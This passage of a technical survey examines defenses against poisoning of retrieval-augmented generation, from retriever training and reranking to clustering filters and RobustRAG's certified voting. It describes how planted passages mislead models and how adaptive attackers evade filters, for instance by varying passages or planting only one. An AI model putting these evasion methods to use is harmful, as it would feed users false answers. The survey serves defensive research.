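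Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't test either defense against an attack designed to defeat it. They argue that an attacker would need a fragment with an unusually long embedding to outweigh the averaging in RAGPart, and that a filter could spot it, but they didn't test this. Some of the older attacks were also weak even without a defense. With two of the retrievers, the gradient-based attacks got planted documents retrieved for only 10% to 18% of Natural Questions queries. In a small follow-up with one of those two retrievers, a stronger version reached 90% without a defense, and each defense reduced that to 6% or less.

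### Training the retriever on false passages

Adversarial training is meant to make the retriever rank false passages lower. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGuard-ZKIP, a defense that uses this training as its first layer. The second layer is a filter that measures how the answer changes when each passage is left out.

Kumar and colleagues started from a small sentence encoder and trained it on groups of three texts: a question q, a correct passage d⁺ and a passage d⁻ that should rank lower. For 30% of the groups, d⁻ was a false version of the correct passage that a language model had written. A third of these versions added invented statements, a third reversed key facts and a third introduced faulty reasoning. In the other groups, d⁻ was a random honest passage. Training minimised

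L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where s is cosine similarity. If the correct passage scores 0.80 and the false one 0.75, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the correct passage leads by at least 0.2.

When 10% of the Natural Questions records had planted versions, attack success fell from 10.1% to 7.2%. At 5%, it rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. Both changes are too small to mean much, because each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. The drop at 10% is fewer than six questions, and the figures at 5% are consistent with a rise from two successes to three out of 33.

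These success rates also understate the danger because Kumar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted passage outranks the correct one and misleads the model. A planted passage in second place still reaches the model, and once the correct passage leads by 0.2, the training objective provides no further pressure to move the planted one out of the top five.

Adversarial training did improve ordinary retrieval. At 10% poisoning, the correct passage reached the top five for 31.9% of questions, compared with 25.9% without it. This was partly because the retriever had been trained on passages containing answers, and Kumar and colleagues warn that it may have memorised which passages went with the training questions. On a medical corpus, attacks succeeded about as often against it as against the ordinary retriever. Kumar and colleagues did not test it against PoisonedRAG,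 whose passages are not rewrites of correct ones.

Training on misleading negatives is an established way to improve retrievers. Tran and colleagues list it among the retrieval-stage defenses, alongside training on typing errors. It works best when wrong passages differ from right ones in a way that carries over to new questions. A retriever can learn little from a false name in an otherwise identical sentence unless it already encodes the fact.

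### Retrievers, similarity measures and keyword search

Switching to another standard retriever gives little protection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 63% of target questions with Contriever, 66% with a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS-MARCO, and 67% with ANCE. Its passages took at least 96% of the top-five places with each retriever. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the retrievers' training, which rewards similarity to relevant text and takes no account of planted text.

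The similarity measure matters more, but only for some attacks. The dot product favours long embedding vectors, while cosine similarity ignores their length. On Natural Questions, switching from the dot product to cosine similarity cut the success rate of Phantom, used here to make the system refuse questions containing a trigger, from 97% to 0%. The success rate of BadRAG, a similar attack, fell from 81% to 35%, while that of black-box PoisonedRAG barely changed, from 63% to 61%. Cosine similarity is therefore a sensible default against attackers who optimise against the retriever, but it does little to stop fluent text on the right subject.

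Hybrid retrieval combines embeddings with keyword search, so a planted passage has to score well on both. The usual keyword method is BM25, which scores a passage by the question words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, attacks on BM25 alone succeeded 0% of the time at up to 20% poisoning and 1.1% of the time at 30%. However, at 10% poisoning BM25 placed the correct passage in the top five for only 7% of questions, so it was hardly usable. *SilentRetrieval* reports that combining BM25 with embedding search reduced the share of its planted documents that reached the top ten from 85% to 79%, and false answers from 58% to 52%.

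### When the false passage is relevant

All these defenses run into trouble because a false passage can be as relevant to a question as a true one. "John Williams wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible" is as relevant to the question of who wrote the theme as the same sentence with Lalo Schifrin's name. To return only the correct sentence, a retriever would already need the answer, which the corpus is supposed to supply.

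Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example "The capital of France is Berlin". They argue that no retrieval-stage defense can stop such a document, because retrievers encode what a text means, not whether it will lead to a false answer. They also suggest that training on harder negatives might help, so the first claim is a little too strong. Even so, a retriever can learn to reject only falsehoods its training has prepared it to recognise.

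Their experiments started from randomly chosen, irrelevant documents, so they did not test the harder case, in which the planted text is itself about the question and may contain no optimised fragment to remove. Zou and colleagues' persuasive passages succeeded on more than half of the target questions in each benchmark, even with nothing added to aid retrieval.

A defender can use information from outside the passage's text. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which adds the authority of a document's source to its retrieval score. This helps only if the attacker can't publish through a trusted source.

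Another defense is to retrieve passages less often. FLARE, a RAG design that Zhang and colleagues tested, first lets the model answer unaided and retrieves passages only if the model gave its answer a low probability. FLARE cut the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 11%, but accuracy under attack was 65%, compared with 82% for ordinary RAG with no attack. FLARE also relies on what the model learned in training, which is weakest on the recent or private facts people use RAG to find.

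### Adding correct texts to the corpus

A defender can also add more correct passages for the retriever to find, without changing the retriever itself. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write texts supporting the right answer to each of 100 target questions. They added either 5 or 30 texts per question and put the question at the start of each text to raise its similarity score. The attacker's five passages per question stayed the same.

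They compared PoisonedRAG with CorruptRAG-AK, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that aims to make each passage persuasive enough to succeed alone. The results on Natural Questions were:

| | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box): attack success | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box): share of top-five places | 96% | 48% | 19% |
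| CorruptRAG-AK: attack success | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK: share of top-five places | 95% | 40% | 17% |

The added texts pushed out planted passages, but that explains only part of the drop. With five added texts, PoisonedRAG passages still filled almost half the retrieved places, or between two and three per question. In Zou and colleagues' original tests, that many were usually enough for the attack to succeed. Those tests used different models, but the other retrieved passages also differed. Most questions bring up only one passage that supports the right answer in the ordinary corpus, but several in the expanded one. The defense therefore makes planted passages less persuasive as well as harder to retrieve.

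CorruptRAG-AK took up slightly fewer places among the retrieved passages than PoisonedRAG but succeeded far more often, because each of its passages influenced the model more. It did even better on MS-MARCO, where it still succeeded 66% of the time after five added texts and 44% after thirty. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also reports that a stronger version of this defense reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions to 1%.

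The choice of retriever and similarity measure mattered more once correct texts were competing with the planted ones to be retrieved. With five added texts, CorruptRAG-AS, a simpler version of the same attack, succeeded 13% of the time with cosine similarity and 46% with the dot product. The fine-tuned Contriever was the most vulnerable retriever, with an attack success rate of 66%, compared with 15% for the original Contriever and 13% for ANCE.

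Texts added to a corpus to make planted passages harder to retrieve have to address the question. Adding ordinary passages helps much less. When *SilentRetrieval* enlarged a corpus from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of questions for which its planted documents reached the top ten results fell only from 86% to 74%.

A defender rarely knows which questions an attacker will choose, and must know the right answers to write the texts. Adding thirty texts for each of the benchmark's 91,535 questions would more than double the corpus. The approach is more realistic for a company that wants to protect a short list of important facts, such as dosages or payment details, and can state each one in several documents. Even then, Zhang and colleagues' results are for an attacker who adds five passages and does not respond when the defender adds thirty.

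## Reranking passages and comparing them with one another

If the retriever returns a planted passage, the system can still move it down the list before the language model reads anything. Many RAG systems already include a step called reranking, which reorders the retrieved passages so that the most relevant come first. Some defenses change how this step scores passages. Others compare the passages with one another and remove groups that look coordinated.

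### Two-stage retrieval

Embedding passages in advance makes a retriever fast, but the encoder then processes each passage without the question. A reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together and gives the pair a relevance score. It can pick up details that separate embeddings miss, such as whether a passage answers the question or only covers the same subject. But it must run once for every pair, which would take far too long for 2.68 million passages. A two-stage system therefore has the retriever pick a short list, say ten passages, and the reranker choose the five to give the language model.

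An ordinary reranker gives little protection because it is trained to reward relevance, and planted passages can be highly relevant. The black-box PoisonedRAG passages repeat the question and then answer it directly, while a genuine article may not mention Lalo Schifrin until its fourth paragraph. The reranker can easily rank the planted passage higher.

*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing rerankers, HLATR and BGE-reranker, against PoisonedRAG with one planted passage per question. The system retrieved ten passages, and GPT-3.5-Turbo read the top five after reranking. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with no reranker, 62% with HLATR and 57% with BGE-reranker. BGE-reranker did much better against an attack whose passages carry an instruction to the model instead of a false claim. It cut that attack's success on Natural Questions from 98% to 43%,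 perhaps because an instruction looks less like an answer.

The planted passages in *Confundo* also survived reranking. Using one planted passage per question, the attack succeeded 78% of the time with a reranker and 88% without one.

### GRADA's similarity graph

Zheng and colleagues' defense, GRADA, scores passages by their similarity to one another. They reasoned that an attacker makes a planted passage resemble the question but pays little attention to whether it resembles the honest passages. They measured an average similarity of 0.82 among honest passages and 0.35 between planted and honest ones.

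GRADA works in four steps:

1. The system retrieves n passages, twice as many as the model will read.
2. It links every pair of passages i and j with a weight wᵢⱼ, based on their similarity.
3. It gives all passages the same starting score, then repeatedly updates each score with sᵢ = (1 − d)/n + d · Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) · sⱼ, where d is 0.85, until the scores settle.
4. It keeps the higher-scoring half.

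The formula comes from PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Each passage divides its score among the others in proportion to how similar they are to it. A passage therefore scores high if it resembles other high-scoring passages.

The most effective version also penalises similarity to the question q:

wᵢⱼ = max(0, sim(i, j) − α · [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)])

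Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.4. If similarity is measured from 0 to 1, two passages with a similarity of 0.8 to each other get a weight of 0.4 when each has a similarity of 0.5 to the question, and 0.08 when each has a similarity of 0.9.

The table shows the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG with one planted passage per question and GPT-3.5-Turbo writing the answers.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
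|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 56% | 59% | 47% |
| BGE-reranker | 47% | 57% | 34% |
| GRADA, embedding similarity | 26% | 49% | 29% |
| GRADA, keyword similarity (BM25) | 14% | 45% | 17% |
| GRADA, keyword similarity and question penalty | 3% | 10% | 9% |

On clean questions, the version with the penalty raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 59% to 62% but lowered it on HotpotQA from 64% to 50%, probably because the documents needed to answer one HotpotQA question may have little in common.

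GRADA makes no calls to a language model, and the penalty version added about 0.05 seconds per question. Much of its effect came from having more passages to choose from than the model would read. On MS-MARCO, attack success was 21% when GRADA only reordered the passages the model was going to read anyway, and 10% when it could also discard some.

All four attacks in these tests were published before GRADA. GRADA's strongest version also relies on planted passages being unusually similar to the question. Kumar and Sahaym greatly weakened a similar rule in RAGuard (Cheng et al.) by removing the copied question from the planted passages, and the same change might weaken GRADA's penalty.

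### CEG-RAG and the reranker's activations

A reranker's final score measures only relevance, but the model computes many intermediate values, called activations, to produce it. These may differ between planted and legitimate passages even when the scores don't. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a detector based on this idea.

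CEG-RAG uses the activations of a cross-encoder to train a classifier through multi-instance learning, a method that trains on groups of items. Each group is the set of passages retrieved for a question. The classifier predicts whether the set contains planted text and which passages are suspicious. If it detects an attack, CEG-RAG replaces those passages with others, so the model still gets the same amount of text.

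On Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of planted passages. Moradi and colleagues describe its false-positive rate as very low. Attack success fell by an average of 88.74%, and results were consistent across different reranker configurations.

These figures are good, but a trained detector learns the traits of the planted passages in its training data, so an attacker may evade it with passages that lack those traits.

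### Ranking by source authority

Relevance and similarity both depend on a passage's text, which the attacker controls. RAGRank, since renamed AuthRank, instead ranks documents by how much support they have elsewhere in the corpus. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (*AuthRank*, 2025) developed it for reports on cyber threats, where new claims are hard to check and attackers can imitate the style of genuine reports.

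AuthRank first builds a citation network. Threat reports rarely cite each other, so a language model compares pairs of documents and rates from 0 to 1 how much the later one continues the earlier one's discussion. The rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one. AuthRank then runs PageRank over the whole corpus, lowers the scores of old documents and raises the scores of documents whose authors' earlier work scored well. When a question arrives, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest authority scores. It also gives the model these scores, with an instruction to prefer passages with high ones.

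Building the network can take a few hours, but this happens before any question arrives. On MS-MARCO, with one to five planted passages per question, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases. That corpus has no author or date information, so the test used only the citation network.

Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about known hacking groups, with ten planted passages for each, in a corpus of about 300 excerpts. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only planted passages, all with low authority, and declined to answer. In another case, one planted blog post described an attacker's web domain as harmless. The model repeated the claim without AuthRank, but answered that it didn't know when AuthRank was used. Jia and colleagues call these cases illustrative, which is fair given how few there are.

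The method gives a low score to the first honest report of a new threat, just as it does to a planted one, because little else in the corpus supports it. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the authority scores. An attacker who did could impersonate a respected author or plant documents that support each other, as web spammers did with links.

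A simpler option is to assign trust by hand. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a trust value, from 1.0 for sources such as the US Federal Register down to 0.1 for unknown ones. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.9 from an unknown source scores 0.09, while an agency publication with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust value of 0.8 scores 0.56. Attacks that added new documents succeeded 0% of the time with RAGShield and 8% to 13% without it, but the corpus held only 500 passages. Another layer, which checks new documents for contradictions with trusted ones, also reached 0% without the trust weighting, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributes. Insiders who altered documents already in the corpus succeeded 17.5% of the time.

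### Removing a suspicious group

An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually puts the same claim in all of them, and several defenses look for this repetition. TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does so in its first stage, before a later stage resolves conflicts between passages. It uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, and looks for a group whose embeddings are suspiciously close together. Jia and colleagues describe TrustRAG as a response to attacks that plant enough passages to overcome defenses based on majority votes or extra honest text.

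A small example shows how two later defenses, RAGDefender and GuardRAG, use the same idea. Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the question about the Mission: Impossible theme. P1, P2 and P3 are reworded copies of the claim that John Williams wrote it. P4 comes from an article on Lalo Schifrin and P5 from one on the television series. Their cosine similarities are:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
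|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P2 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
| P5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

#### RAGDefender

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed RAGDefender to estimate how many passages are planted and then decide which ones they are. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

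1. It clusters the passages into two groups. Here these are P1, P2 and P3 in one group, and P4 and P5 in the other.
2. It finds the five most important words in the set using TF-IDF, a measure that favours words used often in one passage but rarely in the others. It then counts the passages that contain more than half of those words.
3. If more than half of the passages pass that test, it takes the size of the larger group as its estimate of the number planted. Otherwise, it takes the size of the smaller group. Suppose P1, P2 and P3 pass. The estimate is then three.
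4. Three passages form three pairs, so it selects the three most similar pairs in the set. These are P1–P2, P1–P3 and P2–P3.
5. It scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of its selected pairs. P1, P2 and P3 each score 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, while P4 and P5 score 0.
6. It removes the three passages with the highest scores.

For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender replaces the first three steps with a count of the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the levels for the whole set.

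With six planted passages for each honest one on Natural Questions, average attack success was 34% with the first stage alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both. The clustering algorithm also affects attack success. At a ratio of four to one, attack success was 16% with k-means and 6% with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups.

In the main tests, with four planted passages for each honest one, RAGDefender cut PoisonedRAG's success against Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions from 89% to 2%. For GPT-4o, attack success was 8% with equal numbers of planted and honest passages and 3% at four to one, so the filter worked better when there was more repetition to find. It took about 0.8 seconds per question and needed no graphics processor.

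Other results are less convincing. At a ratio of four to one, each set had 20 planted passages and 5 legitimate ones. Kim, Lee and Koo report that RAGDefender estimated 21.4 planted passages on average and detected 94% of the 20 planted ones, or 18.8. If it removed as many passages as it estimated, it also removed two or three of the five legitimate ones on average. The defense also helped much less in BlendedRAG, which combines keyword and embedding search. At six to one, average attack success there fell from 90% to 62%.

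#### GuardRAG

GuardRAG takes ten retrieved passages and deletes near-exact copies (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). It then measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. It uses the midpoint of that gap as the clustering threshold. If the midpoint is above about 0.70, GuardRAG leaves every passage separate to avoid clustering passages that form no clear group.

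In the example, the copies aren't similar enough to be deleted. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance between two passages is √(2 − 2 · cosine similarity), so P1, P2 and P3 are each 0.45 from their nearest neighbour, while P4 and P5 are each 0.89 from theirs. With the threshold at the midpoint of that gap, 0.67, P1, P2 and P3 form a cluster, and P4 and P5 stay separate.

GuardRAG considers only clusters of three or more passages and gives each a suspicion score:

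S = r · log(size + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)

Here r is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, σ is the average distance of the passages from that centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Large, tight clusters close to the question score highest. GuardRAG removes the top-scoring cluster, so the model in the example would read only P4 and P5.

With five planted passages per question, *GuardRAG* reports these success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG:

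| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defense | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, GuardRAG | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, no defense | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, GuardRAG | 2% | 6% | 8% |

The tests also included GPT-5, a more recent model. With GuardRAG, attacks on it succeeded 0% of the time on the first two benchmarks and 6% of the time on MS-MARCO. Answering a question took an average of 7.7 seconds with two consumer graphics cards.

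### Whether planted passages resemble one another

Measurements on existing attacks support the idea that planted passages cluster together. *GuardRAG* examined 900 cases from three attacks on three benchmarks. The planted passages were closer to each other than to the honest passages in 896 cases, and they all fell into one cluster in 862. Kim, Lee and Koo found an average similarity of 0.976 among planted passages on MS-MARCO, compared with 0.309 among honest ones.

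This resemblance comes partly from how researchers built the attacks. In black-box PoisonedRAG, for example, all the passages planted for a question contain that question. An attack can meet both the retrieval and the generation condition without this resemblance.

GRADA's assumption that planted passages differ from honest ones has weaker support. On MS-MARCO, *GuardRAG* found that black-box planted passages were closer to honest passages (an average distance of 0.60) than honest passages were to one another (0.68). The two papers measured similarity differently, so GRADA's gap between 0.82 and 0.35 may depend on the measure used.

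#### Attackers who vary their passages

Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender against an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the planted passages less alike. With two planted passages for each honest one on MS-MARCO, RAGDefender cut attack success from 97% to 15%. Synonyms and paraphrasing worked no better for the attacker. When the attacker planted several groups of passages, each with a different false answer, RAGDefender cut attack success from 99% to 18%.

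GuardRAG had a stronger test, with two kinds of attacker. The first split five planted passages into groups of three and two, and succeeded only 6% of the time. GuardRAG removed 99% of those passages, so the two groups must usually have ended up in the same cluster. The second attacker could see how the defense responded and chose passages accordingly. This attacker succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defense. Accuracy was 64%, and more than a quarter of the retrieved planted passages got through. GuardRAG still provided substantial protection, but much less than the main results suggest.

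#### One planted passage

An attacker can also avoid forming a group by planting only one passage. GuardRAG ignores clusters of fewer than three passages, so it can remove a lone planted passage only if it also removes honest ones. Its tests used three or five planted passages, and the paper acknowledges that the method may become unreliable when there are only a few.

RAGDefender has a similar problem. If it estimates that one passage is planted, it selects only the most similar pair, gives both passages the same score, and removes one of them. If the planted passage is not in that pair, RAGDefender keeps it and removes an honest one. In a test with a single planted passage on HotpotQA, attack success against Vicuna-7B was 20%, the same as with equal numbers of planted and honest passages. Kim, Lee and Koo take this as evidence that the defense still works, but they give no success rate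 without the defense for comparison.

GRADA's main results, by contrast, all come from tests with one planted passage. Its assumption is most plausible in this case, because no other planted passage can raise that one's score.

Attackers succeed less often when they plant fewer passages. But in Dahal and Xiong's rerun of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the attack still succeeded more than half the time with one passage, and some newer attacks are designed to work with a single document.

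#### A planted majority

When planted passages outnumber honest ones, GRADA can make the attack worse. In the five-passage example, its basic version gives P1, P2 and P3 scores of about 0.22 each and P4 and P5 about 0.16 each. The three copies raise each other's scores, so GRADA ranks them first.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that planted passages are in the minority. They suggest retrieving at least twice as many passages as the model needs and merging repeated planted passages before reranking. They argue that retrieving the extra passages guarantees an honest majority, but it doesn't quite guarantee one, because five planted passages among ten are exactly half.

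The clustering methods handle a majority of planted passages better. When three of five retrieved passages were planted, GuardRAG's filter cut attack success on HotpotQA from 76% to 8%, but accuracy was only 60% because few genuine passages remained. Retrieving ten passages raised accuracy to 86%. RAGDefender kept attack success low with up to six planted passages for each genuine one, but at a hundred to one, attack success reached 82% on HotpotQA with LLaMA-7B.

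#### Near-duplicate honest passages

Honest passages can also repeat each other. Newspapers reprint the same agency story, and a company may copy one policy into several manuals. GRADA tends to favour such passages because they support each other, but clustering methods can mistake them for an attack.

*GuardRAG* tested this on clean questions. Adding near-exact copies of correct passages left accuracy at 90%, because the filter deletes such copies before clustering. Adding paraphrases lowered accuracy to 72%, and the filter removed 36% of honest passages. A separate example used the question of which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four honest ones correctly named Lehigh County. GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and removed them. The model still answered correctly, but its only remaining passage was an irrelevant one about apartments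 for rent.

RAGDefender's tests on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO largely avoided this problem because each set had only one honest passage with the answer, and the other honest passages were only loosely related to the question. Results could be worse in a corpus where several honest documents state the same fact.

GuardRAG's removal of large, tight clusters also conflicts with the defense of adding correct texts to the corpus. If one model writes all the added texts for a question, they may form such a cluster.

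## Answering from separate passages and combining the answers

RobustRAG, the defense that Xiang and colleagues built to achieve certified accuracy, has the language model answer from small groups of passages separately. It then combines the answers so that each group has only a limited influence on the result. Unlike filters and rerankers, RobustRAG does not need to identify planted passages. It lets them reach the model and limits their effect on the answer, so it targets the generation condition. Because this limit holds whatever a planted passage contains, researchers can prove for some questions that no attack within the corruption budget can make the answer wrong.

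### Separate answers

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved passages in one prompt, so a planted passage can affect how the model treats the legitimate ones. Xiang and colleagues give ordinary RAG a certified accuracy of 0% because an attacker could write too many different texts to list, and no known method bounds the effect of the worst one.

RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω and gives the model the question with one group at a time. By default ω is 1, so ten passages produce ten answers. An attacker who controls k' passages can corrupt at most k' of these answers. The others are exactly what they would have been without the attack, because the model didn't see any planted text while writing them. This works equally well against false claims and hidden instructions.

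The proofs assume an attacker who knows the whole defense and can insert any text at any rank among the top k, but can't edit the honest passages or change their relative order. Each of the k' planted passages pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the top k, so the best k − k' honest passages always remain, and the proofs rely only on these.

They also require the model to give the same output for the same input. Xiang and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo didn't offer fully repeatable output, so the researchers averaged its results over five runs. Its certified figures are therefore less strict than those for the two open models they tested.

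### Majority voting and its certificate

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the leading option among the honest passages sure to remain, and V₂ the number for the runner-up. Planted passages can add at most k' votes to the runner-up, and they can't take any away from the leader. The leader is certain to win if

V₁ − V₂ > k'

If the leader is also the correct option, the question counts towards certified accuracy.

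Suppose the question about the Mission: Impossible theme comes with four composers to choose from. The system retrieves ten passages, and the attacker's budget is one passage. Of the nine honest passages that remain, five name Lalo Schifrin, one wrongly names John Williams and three give no answer. Schifrin leads by four votes, more than the one vote the attacker can add, so the question passes. At most, the attacker can add a second vote for Williams, which makes the result 5–2.

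Now suppose that only two of the nine name Schifrin, one names Williams and six give no answer. A planted passage can turn this one-vote lead into a 2–2 tie. The result then depends on how the system breaks ties, so the question fails.

A larger budget hurts the defender in two ways, because each planted passage adds a false vote and pushes out an honest passage. In the example that passed, suppose the eighth and ninth honest passages both name Schifrin. With two planted passages, the honest votes are 4–1, and the lead of three is still large enough. With three, they are 3–1, and the lead of two is too small.

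No question can pass once half the passages are planted, because the leading answer needs more than k' honest votes and only k − k' passages are honest. With ten passages, a guarantee is possible against at most four planted ones, and then at least five of the six honest passages must agree on the answer.

RAGPart, the retrieval defense that averages document fragments, also counts votes but lacks the same guarantee. Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that such proofs cover a single decision, while a retriever returns several documents. A planted document that loses the vote for first place can still come second and reach the model. Returning only the top document would avoid this, but they expect it to severely reduce the system's usefulness.

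### Keyword aggregation

Votes are harder to count when a question has no fixed answer options. One reply may say "Lalo Schifrin" and another "It was written by Schifrin". If a system treats these as different answers, the votes for the correct answer are split, and a few identical false replies can win.

*SMSR* (2026), which deals with false entries planted in an AI agent's memory, measured the size of this problem. The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system voted on the literal text of the replies, but only 13.3% when it counted the verdicts in those same replies. The 13.3% was partly luck, since the rate averaged 37.8% over 30 repetitions, but the difference is still large.

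RobustRAG counts keywords instead of whole replies:

1. The model answers from each passage alone. Let n be the number of replies other than "I don't know".
2. Software extracts keywords from each of the n replies. These are mainly nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, along with phrases made of neighbouring keywords. A keyword counts once per reply, however often the reply repeats it.
3. The system keeps every keyword whose count is at least μ = min(α · n, β).
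4. It sorts these keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes the final answer without seeing the passages again.

The first part of the threshold, α · n, rises with the number of replies, so the filter doesn't delete everything when few passages contain an answer. The second part, β, stops the threshold from rising too far when there are many replies. For short answers, the default values are α = 0.2 and β = 3. With ten passages, α · n is never more than 2, so β has no effect. In practice, the rule is:

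| Replies other than "I don't know" | Threshold μ | Mentions a keyword needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.2 to 1 | 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.2 to 2 | 2 |

A single planted passage can give a false name only one mention, so the filter removes the name only when there are at least six replies. With these defaults, the filter would remove nothing in a system that retrieves only five passages.

#### The three classes of keywords

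The proof sorts keywords by how often the honest replies mention them. Suppose the attacker can plant one passage, and at least five of the nine remaining honest passages give an answer. If the planted passage also gives one, there are six to ten replies, so a keyword needs two mentions.

- A keyword with two or more honest mentions always stays.
- The attacker can decide whether a keyword with one honest mention stays, because the planted passage can supply the second.
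- A keyword with no honest mentions never stays, because the planted passage can raise its count only to one.

For other budgets, let c be the number of honest mentions of a keyword and n the number of honest replies. The keyword is sure to stay if c ≥ min(α(n + k'), β), and it can't stay if c + k' < min(α(n + k'), β). Otherwise, the attacker controls whether it stays.

The attacker therefore has a finite number of choices. The certification procedure lists every combination of the keywords in the middle class, adds the keywords that are sure to stay, and has the model answer from each resulting set. The question passes if all the answers are correct. The middle class usually has fewer than ten keywords, and nine would give 512 sets.

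Suppose six of the nine honest passages give an answer, five naming Lalo Schifrin and one naming Danny Elfman. For simplicity, this example counts each full name as one keyword. Schifrin's name always stays, Elfman's may stay, and John Williams's can't. The model could therefore receive either Schifrin alone or both Schifrin and Elfman. If it answers "Lalo Schifrin" in both cases, no single planted passage can change the result.

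The proof fails if only four honest passages give an answer, even if all four name Schifrin. A planted passage brings the number of replies to five and the threshold to 1, so "John Williams" is kept even if it appears only once. The attacker could also use any other words, so there is no finite list of keyword sets to check. The model might well still choose Schifrin, but nobody has proved that it would. The proof would have held under a simple vote, because Schifrin has a lead of four among the honest passages.

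Raising α to 0.3 would remove the false name, because the threshold for five replies would then be 1.5. The default of 0.2 also can't give any guarantee against two planted passages among ten, because together they can raise any word to two mentions and the threshold never exceeds 2. But a higher α also removes correct keywords that only one or two passages support.

Two versions of the paper illustrate the trade-off. The 2024 version used an α of 0.3 and reported that Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 45% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and an accuracy of 59% without an attack. The revised version gives 0.2 as the default α and reports a certified accuracy of 38% and an accuracy of 71% without an attack. The change in α may not explain the difference, because an appendix to the revised version lists 0.3 for the same certified score, and other details may also have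 changed.

### Decoding aggregation

RobustRAG's other method combines the model's probabilities at each token instead of combining complete replies. It needs the probability of every possible next token, which many commercial services don't provide.

The system first leaves out any passage for which the model would say "I don't know" with a probability of at least 0.99. It then builds the answer one token at a time:

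1. For each remaining passage, the model reads the question, that passage and the answer so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. The system adds up each token's probabilities over all the passages. Let A be the highest total and B the second highest.
3. If A − B is greater than a threshold η, the system writes the leading token.
4. Otherwise, it writes the token that the model would choose with no retrieved passages. Call this the unaided token.

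A probability can't be higher than 1, so each planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. This means k' planted passages can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most k', however confident the model is in the false answer.

Suppose the honest passages give "Lalo" a total of 4.1 as the first token and "John" a total of 0.4. One planted passage can add at most 1 to the total for "John", raising it to 1.4, so "Lalo" still wins. The same calculation has to succeed for each later token. If the totals had been 2.3 and 1.8, the planted passage could have put "John" ahead.

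#### The cases in the proof

For the certificate, A and B are the totals from the honest passages sure to remain. After an attack, the gap lies somewhere between A − B − k' and A − B + k'. This leaves four possibilities at each token:

- If A − B > η + k', the gap stays above η whatever the attacker does. The system always writes the leading token.
- If A − B is at most η + k' but greater than the absolute difference between η and k', the attacker can push the gap below η, but can't put another token ahead by more than η. The system writes either the leading token or the unaided one.
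- If A − B is above 0 and at most η − k', the gap can't exceed η in either direction. The system always writes the unaided token.
- In every other case, the attacker may be able to insert a token of their choice, and the proof fails.

When the attacker can choose between two tokens, the certification procedure follows both, so the possible answers form a tree. If the proof holds to the end of every branch, the procedure scores all the finished answers and takes the worst score.

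For short answers, η is 0, so only two of the cases can occur. If the gap is greater than k', the leading token is safe; otherwise, the proof fails. This is the voting rule with probabilities in place of whole votes.

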